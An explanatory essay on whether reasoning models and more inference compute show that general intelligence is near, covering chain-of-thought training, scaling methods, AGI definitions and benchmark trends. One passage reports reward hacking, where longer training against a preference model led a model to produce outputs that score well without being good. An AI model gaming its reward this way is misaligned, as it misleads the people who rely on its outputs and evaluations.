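# Do reasoning models that use more inference compute show that general intelligence is near?

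## What are reasoning models, and what would count as evidence that general intelligence is near?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of steps before answering. Developers make one by further training an ordinary language model, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024, and by 2026 all the leading models could work this way. Reasoning models usually do better when they can use more computation to produce an answer, which researchers call inference compute or test-time compute. Some forecasters take this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is close. Whether they are right depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "AGI" means, since people in the field use the term in several incompatible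 ways.

### Tokens and chains of thought

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Each run takes about the same amount of computation whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum, so a model that has to answer at once can use very little computation on the hard sum.

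*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked in the usual way how many apples are left, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked example of a different sum, the same model, without retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Once the model has written the "3", its next run takes that as input, and only a one-step sum remains.

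This trick helped most on problems with several steps. On a set of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models, while on one-step problems it barely changed or fell. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gains, Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots instead of the working. Accuracy was about the same as with no working, and this was also true when the working came after the answer.

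It is safest to read a chain of thought as text that raises the chance of a right answer and may or may not describe how the model reached it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects several reasons for this caution. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University got strings of dots to work in place of written reasoning, and another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models had minimal effect on the answer. Much of this work used smaller, open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

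### Training on answers that a program can check

Prompting only draws on what a model can already do. To improve a model's reasoning, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Earlier chatbots learned this way from a second model that predicted which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces the preference model with a simple check of whether the answer is correct. For mathematics, *DéjàQ* (2026) describes comparing the model's answer with the known one, and for programming, the check runs the code against a set of tests.

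The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the procedure in detail. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and a program marked the final answers. Attempts also earned credit for keeping the working and the answer in separate marked sections, but nothing judged the working. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others on the same question:

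*score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. If all 16 attempts fail, they all equal the average, so every score is zero and the question gives the training step no information about correctness. The model therefore has to reach a right answer sometimes before this kind of training can help.

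During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model began to check earlier steps and start over, often after the word "wait". DeepSeek-AI had skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

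R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added example conversations and a round of imitation training on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of which involved no reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). It also brought back preference models for tasks that a program can't grade, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final round. DeepSeek-AI found that longer training against a preference model could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. The method is strongest where answers can be checked easily and reliably, and much of the later argument depends on this.

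### From o1 to a standard feature

The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts people had used since 2022. o1 produced much better results than those prompts had. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model. o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks in ordinary language.

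OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought hidden and did not publish its training recipe. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with readable chains and downloadable weights, which is why much of the academic research on reasoning models concerns R1 and its relatives. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that by mid-2025 every major laboratory had adopted the approach and OpenAI planned to merge its reasoning models with its ordinary ones. o1 is now obsolete. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a well-known open problem in mathematics.

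### What people mean by AGI

One family of definitions requires a system to perform as well as people across the range of human tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that loose versions let whoever makes the claim choose both the tasks and the humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter version, in which AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence tests, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, and solving novel problems on the spot rose from 0 to 7, while long-term storage of new information stayed at 0. This pattern looks like what reasoning training should produce, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4 in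 many other ways.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, not as performance on tasks. Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at any given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because the person must have used it to learn the game, but we cannot infer it from a chess program's skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a model that reaches expert level after millions of practice problems has shown little general intelligence.

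The third definition is economic. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition matters most to anyone worried about jobs, but it mixes ability with the economics of deployment, because a machine can displace a worker by being cheaper, without matching the worker's intelligence.

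Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the competing definitions, only the loose performance definition supported the claim. The ten-ability test and the skill-acquisition definition did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on whether AI is actually replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the details deserve some caution, but the disagreement between the definitions is clear from their wording.

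The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that AGI is a milestone at all. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had immediate effects. With AGI, they argue, no particular threshold of ability has special significance, and even a very capable system would change the economy only as firms build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise, which took decades for electricity and computing. They grant that a more competent successor to o3, OpenAI's follow-up to o1, might satisfy some definitions of AGI, but they expect it would still fail at many real tasks, partly because it could not learn new skills from experience without further training.

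This is a strong objection to treating a company's announcement of AGI as an event with automatic consequences, but a weaker one to forecasting. Forecasters can still ask when a system will pass a stated test, provided they don't assume that the world changes on that date.

### What evidence would look like

An observation supports "AGI is near" only if it is more to be expected when AGI is near than when it is not. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

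*probability of the observation if AGI is near ÷ probability of the observation if it is not*

An observation should raise one's confidence that general intelligence is near if it is more likely when that is true than when it is false. If it is equally likely either way, it should change nothing, however impressive it is, and if it is less likely, it counts against. These probabilities have values only if "near" refers to a particular date and "general intelligence" has a particular definition.

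If AGI were near, we would certainly expect a high score in a mathematics contest. But contest problems have the short, checkable answers that the training needs, so we would also expect a high score from a method that works on such problems and little else. The likelihood ratio is therefore not far above 1, which makes the score weak evidence that AGI is near. A large gain on work that no program can grade would be stronger evidence, as would a model that learned an unfamiliar skill from as little practice as a person needs, because we would not expect either from a narrow method. Repeated failure at such tasks is evidence that AGI is further off.

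A high score on familiar puzzles is also weaker evidence that AGI is near than a high score on new ones, because it is much more likely even if AGI is far away. The ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles from coloured grids that are meant to be new to every test-taker. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it supplied the grids as numbers and did not mention the puzzle set or which number stood for which colour. The model's chain of thought still used the right colours, and the foundation concluded that the training data contained plenty of these puzzles.

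### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether the gains are general. The ARC Prize Foundation says reasoning models show the first real signs of adaptive intelligence in language models, but that they automate a field only when the underlying model already knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. Kambhampati suspects that the models combine remembered patterns of reasoning and do not usually learn a general procedure. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied in Quanta Magazine that a prominent set of negative results reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2025)* argues that the training works in domains where answers can be checked, but that claims of better reasoning should stay provisional until tests control for side effects such as overconfidence.

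The second dispute is about creativity and involves three kinds of thinking. Convergent thinking works towards one or a few correct answers. Divergent thinking produces many different possible answers or ideas. Exploratory thinking proceeds without a fixed goal steering each step, as when someone free-associates or follows up whatever seems interesting.

Training that rewards only correct final answers is designed to produce convergent thinking. Critics suspect that it crowds out the other two kinds, and that a system without them could not do the original work people expect from general intelligence. The early evidence from R1 is mixed. DeepSeek-AI reports that the model explored alternative approaches more as training went on. Marjanović and colleagues studied the finished model's chains of thought and found that it framed problems in new ways mostly near the start of a chain. After that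 it tended to return to framings it had already tried, which they call rumination.

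## How does spending more inference compute improve an answer, and when does it stop helping?

The rumination that Marjanović and colleagues saw in R1's chains of thought used up tokens without bringing the model closer to an answer. Extra inference compute only helps if the model, or the software around it, uses it well. There are two basic ways to use it. In sequential (or serial) scaling, the model writes one longer chain, in which later steps build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts, and something then has to choose between them. Guided search and teams of agents combine the two.

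### One longer chain

Mistakes accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Suppose the model rereads its work and fixes nine in ten of its errors. The error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The model still makes as many errors on its first attempt at each step, but it uses some extra tokens to find and fix most of them. This is why R1-Zero's tendency to write "wait" and go back over its work helped so much.

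The benefit depends heavily on how well the model checks its work. A model that repairs only one error in ten gets from 37% to about 40%. If it repairs nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in a hundred, it ends up at about 33%, which is worse than not checking. This may partly explain why older models gained little from thinking longer. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gives the original GPT-4 as an example.

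### Many attempts, and the problem of choosing

The alternative is to start again from scratch many times. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model solves a problem in only 2% of attempts (p = 2%), it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (k = 100).

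This formula applies to a single problem, and it gives the wrong result if p is a model's average score on a test. A model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest would average 2%, and would still score 2% with a hundred attempts at each problem. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much repetition helps in practice. *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, an overview of these methods, summarises an early experiment, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues (2024). They increased the number of attempts per problem by a factor of 10,000 and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt (also known as pass@k). Coverage rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

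Higher coverage gives the user a more accurate answer only if a verifier can pick out a right one from the attempts. A proof checker is nearly perfect, but most verifiers make mistakes, and even a few mistakes matter when right answers are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts with p = 2%, it will accept on average about two right answers and two wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right about half the time. Making 10,000 attempts doesn't help, because about half of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

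When there is no verifier, the usual substitute is a vote among the model's answers, the method that raised R1-Zero's AIME score. If each of three votes is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of the time. If each vote is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, the majority is right only 35% of the time. If the wrong votes never agree and ties are broken at random, the winning answer is right about 50% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model produces most often, so once there are enough votes to identify that answer, adding more doesn't change the result.

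In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared these methods on a wider range of problems than the usual mathematics. They ran four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including graduate-level science questions, calendar planning, mazes and two classic hard search problems. In one test, they sampled five answers to each question and recorded both the average accuracy and the accuracy that a perfect verifier would achieve by picking the best of the five.

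The results varied a lot between tasks. On 3SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, GPT-4o averaged 13% and reached 35% with the best of five answers, while the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96%. On GPQA, the set of science questions, GPT-4o averaged 48% and reached 74% with the best of five, close to the best reasoning model's average of 78%. Balachandran and colleagues infer from this narrow gap that a model that learned to pick the best of GPT-4o's answers would nearly match the best reasoning model on GPQA.

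That seems too generous, because GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75^5). GPT-4o's best of five is no better than that. The 3SAT result is more informative because random guesses are much less likely to include a valid assignment, and the gap there stayed wide.

Balachandran and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as problems got harder, and that using more tokens did not guarantee better results. On the 2025 AIME, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three points of each other, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On GPQA, the reasoning models spent more tokens on chemistry and biology questions but scored lower on them. Perfect verification raised every model's score, even when the number of attempts increased as much as 50-fold. This suggests that the models could often produce a right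 answer but not reliably recognise it.

### Guided search and teams of agents

Checking only finished answers wastes compute, because an attempt that goes wrong at the second step still runs to the end. Guided search scores partial solutions and drops the weak ones early. The scorer is often a process reward model, a second model that rates individual steps.

If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, which takes about 10,000 steps. If a perfect scorer checks each step so that the model can retry the wrong ones, the model needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. An imperfect scorer removes much of this advantage. If it accepts every correct step but also one in ten wrong steps, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time.

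According to *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, Snell and colleagues (2024) compared two methods: search using a process reward model, and adapting the model's distribution of answers to each prompt. By allocating compute according to each question's difficulty, they got a small model to match or beat one 14 times its size. This can't work for every question, because search can't find the right step if the small model never produces it.

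More recent work has automated the choice of method. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes a project called AutoTTS, which treats most of the known methods as mixtures of width (how many attempts run at once) and depth (how long each one gets). The researchers stored many attempts in advance, and a coding agent then wrote and tested rules for when to start, extend or abandon one. On contest mathematics, the agent's rules matched the accuracy of a vote among 64 complete attempts while using about 70% fewer tokens, so most of the tokens in the vote were evidently unnecessary.

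Developers can also run several copies of a model as agents that divide up a task, exchange results and check each other's work. This makes sense when parts of the task can be done separately. It is less reliable for checking work, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes and so agree on a wrong answer.

Whether width or depth helps more depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one deep attempt with several shallower ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped most with medical conversations and expert questions that the models answered without tools. They helped least with tasks such as programming, where the model changes files and runs commands as it goes, probably because each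 new attempt has to repeat the groundwork.

In the same study, models could submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. In one condition the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer, and in the other it reported whether the answer was correct. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. A person with a genuine question doesn't get this feedback, so the scores with feedback are closer to coverage than to ordinary accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues did remove the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so the models couldn't reach the answer by elimination.

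### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute

OpenAI launched o1 with a chart of its accuracy on the AIME against the compute it used for each answer. Accuracy climbed from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold, and the points lay close to a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that the compute axis was logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. On that trend, going from a million tokens to ten million improves accuracy only as much as going from a thousand to ten thousand.

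The most convincing explanation, from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, but a benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, so each larger budget lets models solve more of them.

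To see how this produces a straight line, suppose a fifth of the tasks in a benchmark need between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, another fifth need between 100,000 and a million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds 20 percentage points to the score. Repeated attempts work similarly. If each attempt has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 18% with 10 attempts to 87% with 100, and is nearly 100% with 1,000. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance, reaching the same probabilities takes about ten times as many attempts. Averaging these curves over enough problems of different difficulty gives a steady climb.

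If this is right, the straight line on the o1 chart depends on how difficulty is spread across the test as well as on the model. The line will continue only as long as a larger budget lets the model do more of the tasks. When the remaining tasks are ones the model can't do at any budget, the line goes flat, and this can't be predicted from the earlier part of the line.

Not every curve has this shape. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, distinguishes it from a power law, in which each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the score by the same factor. A power law suits open-ended scores better than percentages, which can't go above 100. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that, in the results it examined, performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models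 from every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute.

### How a chain divides up a problem

AISI's explanation covers a whole set of tasks. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, consider a single problem and ask why working in steps should help at all. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers. With more possible answers, smaller differences in the question separate one answer from another, so a model that has learned from a fixed amount of data makes more mistakes. Under their assumptions, the error of a direct answer grows as

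*N^(2/d)*

where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the questions can vary. A chain of thought replaces this one large choice with n smaller ones. If every step has the same number of options, which Nadgir and colleagues show is the best arrangement, that number is N^(1/n). Adding up the chances of a slip at each step gives an error proportional to

*n × N^(2/(dn))*

For a made-up example, take a million possible answers and d = 6. The formula then simplifies to n × 10^(2/n).

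| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 5 | about 16 | 13 |
| 20 | about 2 | 25 |
| 100 | about 1.15 | 105 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few steps. The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, or 4.6 in this example. Beyond that the error rises, and with 100 steps it is slightly higher than if the model had answered at once. At 100 steps there are only 1.15 options per step on average, which means that the chain contains a lot of redundancy, with many routes to the same answer. A step here means a real decision, and most tokens don't involve one. When Nadgir and colleagues ran a model over worked solutions to school mathematics problems, its uncertainty about the next token was about a tenth of what it was on ordinary text.

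In this result, the best length grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so squaring the number of answers only doubles the length. This is a different logarithmic relationship from the one on the o1 chart. The analysis adds to AISI's account a reason why returns diminish within one problem and a reason why they can turn negative.

The formula doesn't account for a model noticing and fixing its own mistakes, which is a large part of what reasoning models do in their longer chains of thought. For a model that checks its work well, the best chain length could be much greater than the formula predicts. Nadgir and colleagues also assume that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible. They think this holds for convergent tasks such as logic, mathematics and programming, but that the analysis may not fit divergent tasks such as creative writing, which have a very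 wide range of acceptable answers.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Experiments have found the peak that this theory predicts. Nadgir and colleagues instructed two conventional models to reason at different lengths, and the models made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on two sets of mathematics problems. The results on AIME problems were less clear. The researchers divided these problems into four groups, choosing the boundaries that gave the clearest signal, but the hardest group still had no obvious best length. They accept that this does not prove that an optimum exists.

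Marjanović and colleagues found the same rise and fall in R1. Accuracy dropped considerably when reasoning chains were extremely long, and the best range of lengths differed from problem to problem. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a "critical length" across ten logic and tracking tasks and a mixture of conventional and reasoning models. Researchers call the decline beyond the peak overthinking.

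Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because models tend to write longer chains on harder problems. A model that hasn't found a solution keeps writing, so its longest chains would fail more often even if the extra length did no harm. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that an unusually long answer can be a sign that the model is having difficulty. Experiments that vary the chain length for the same problem, as Nadgir and colleagues did, are more trustworthy than comparisons between the long and short chains a model happens to produce.

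Inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, is the more serious case. McFadyen and colleagues cite Gema and colleagues (2025) as evidence that longer runs can reduce performance. The arithmetic above shows that this can happen when checking introduces more errors than it fixes, or when voting favors a wrong answer that the model tends to repeat. Both problems can occur even when the question isn't too hard for the model, and a larger compute budget makes both worse.

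More often, extra compute stops helping. On HealthBench, which scores medical answers against physicians' criteria, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks this is because compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

A flat curve can also come from the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or turns, or poor handling of the model's memory, can produce a plateau unrelated to the model's ability. They gave models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on their main benchmarks, at least ten times the usual amount, and several curves were still rising at the point where older tests would have stopped.

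### Compute extrapolation

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that, for some models, the point at which more inference compute stops helping depends on how much compute they used per task during training. Suppose the longest chains of thought in a model's reinforcement learning ran to 100,000 tokens. The model might improve with more tokens up to about 100,000 and gain nothing from a million. Or it might keep improving at a million tokens, or even a billion, although it was never trained at anything like that length. Tillman calls this second possibility compute extrapolation.

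Tillman defines T as the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used T or less. A method shows compute extrapolation if using more than T on a task still improves performance. Tillman uses this threshold rather than the maximum because a single enormous training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much.

Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of T at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond T with the trend below it. If f is the curve fitted to performance below T, then at any larger amount of compute C

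*actual performance = f(T) + slope × (f(C) − f(T))*

Suppose a model scores 50% at T and has been gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. At 100 times T, the old trend predicts 70%. If the model scores 60%, it has gained half the predicted points, so the slope is 0.5. If it then stops improving, the ceiling is 100 times T. A slope of zero means the model doesn't improve beyond T. Tillman guesses that the slope will fall as compute goes far beyond T, but that in many cases the ceiling will be very high, from a thousand to a million times T, or there will be no absolute ceiling.

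Tillman says there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way. He thinks laboratories began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to be strongest in areas like mathematics and hacking, where incremental progress is easy to recognise. That fits with guided search, where a long search is practical only if the signal about each step is reliable. He also expects improvements from better management of the model's memory and from larger groups of agents.

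AISI's results are at least consistent with the claim about newer models. Newer models gained more from additional compute than older ones. Some of AISI's hacking tasks took up to 50 million tokens, and the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on that test and made progress that earlier models could not.

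Long runs like these consist of many short stretches of reasoning. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, each call to the model allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and when the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model had written. The model could have practised stretches of that length many times in training. Keeping a project on course across hundreds of them, as in a run of 10 million tokens, would be new, and the harness is partly responsible for that.

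The difference matters for forecasting because a model with compute extrapolation can reach levels of performance that never occurred in its training, if somebody pays for the compute, while a model without it first needs more training on longer tasks. But outsiders can't tell which kind a model is, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training (T). If performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens, that would be strong evidence of extrapolation if T were one million, but no evidence if the model had regularly trained on tasks of 100 million.

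## What is the argument that reasoning models bring general intelligence closer?

The main argument that reasoning models bring general intelligence closer does not depend on compute extrapolation. Benjamin Todd made the case for general readers in early 2025, in an essay called *Teaching AI to reason*. The argument has five premises:

1. Earlier language models knew a great deal but could not reliably reason through a hard problem.
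2. Reinforcement learning gives them this ability.
3. Performance then rises with more training and with more inference compute.
4. Developers can keep increasing both for years.
5. Models that reason well can do much of the work of AI research, so each generation helps to build the next one sooner.

Todd thought this might lead straight to AGI within two years, though he expected problems with reliability and perception to make it take longer.

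### Was reasoning the missing ability?

Some of the best early evidence came from Blocksworld, a test designed by sceptics in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, a post from late 2024, discusses results from Kambhampati's group. The best earlier model had succeeded 57.6% of the time, while o1-preview, the first public version of o1, succeeded 97.8% of the time. On a version that disguises the problem with unfamiliar words, earlier models had scored below 5% and o1-preview scored 52.8%. The post's author had treated Blocksworld as one of the main reasons to doubt that language models could reason generally, and now raised from 65% to 80% the probability that the current architecture, with tools, would do original AI research.

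The disguised version is more informative because remembered solutions help less there. A commenter correctly objected that success on toy problems doesn't show that a model can cope with real-world complexity. The author claimed only that o1-preview had undermined the best evidence that language models can't reason about new problems at all.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning supplies the ability. In the November 2026 OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that a model already has. Before this stage, the model is called the base model, and developers have pre-trained it to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began training models to use a chain of thought because GPT-4 could already do so productively.

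If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, developers can get further by doing more of it. If it mainly makes existing abilities reliable, the base model limits the gains, and pre-training has to improve too. The truth is probably in between. The model has to answer a question correctly at least occasionally for training to help, but training can then make that rare success dependable, which may let the model answer harder questions.

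Todd pointed out that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 had probably cost only about $1 million, so a large company could spend a thousand times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also expected high returns in 2025, but its forecast covered only "at least the next year". A thousandfold increase from such a small base can happen only once, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Progress in the first few years of reasoning models may therefore have been faster than developers can sustain.

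### What has improved, and how fast?

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model from June 2024, scored 130.0. Three months later o1-preview scored 135.9, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The average gain from o1-preview to GPT-6 Astra was about 15.5 points a year.

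These points have no natural unit. To see where such a scale comes from, consider an index that Epoch built from mathematics tests and put on a comparable scale. It assumes that

*probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))*

where *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. A steady climb in the index therefore means steady progress only in the units that this equation defines. It does not mean that a model 30 points higher is a fixed amount closer to general intelligence.

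METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time, and most of the tasks are in software. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
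| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, gives a similar doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with 7 months in METR's first estimate. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 each year, while doubling every 7 months multiplies it by about 3.3.

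The latest time horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it fails. Since o1, the horizon has doubled every 4.8 months if the true figure is 5 hours, which is still faster than before, or every 2.1 months if it is 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

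FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, is also no longer a useful measure. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch then declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems in between, but corrections can't account for a gap that large.

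### Did reasoning training cause the gains?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible growth curves on four measures of progress. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On three measures (the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index), the best description overall was two straight lines, one for conventional models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

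The argument that general intelligence is near depends mainly on the steeper line rather than the higher start. Suppose conventional models gain 8 points a year and some milestone is 40 points away, or five years at that rate. A single jump of 4 points would bring the milestone forward by six months. Doubling the rate would bring it forward by two and a half years, and would bring more distant milestones forward by more. But the steeper line is harder to establish. Epoch found that on any single measure, several other upward-bending curves also predicted well.

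Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Another difficulty is that something other than reasoning models may have started the acceleration. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on the Capabilities Index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024, but o1-preview did not come out until September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming, and some outside observers suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on code.

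The early date could also be a product of the method. Suppose scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 3 points in September 2024, and then rise by 15 points a year. If an analyst fits two connected lines to these scores, the lines will meet 3 ÷ (15 − 8) = 0.43 years before the jump, in April 2024. So the date is compatible with reasoning models being the cause, but it doesn't favour them over an earlier cause.

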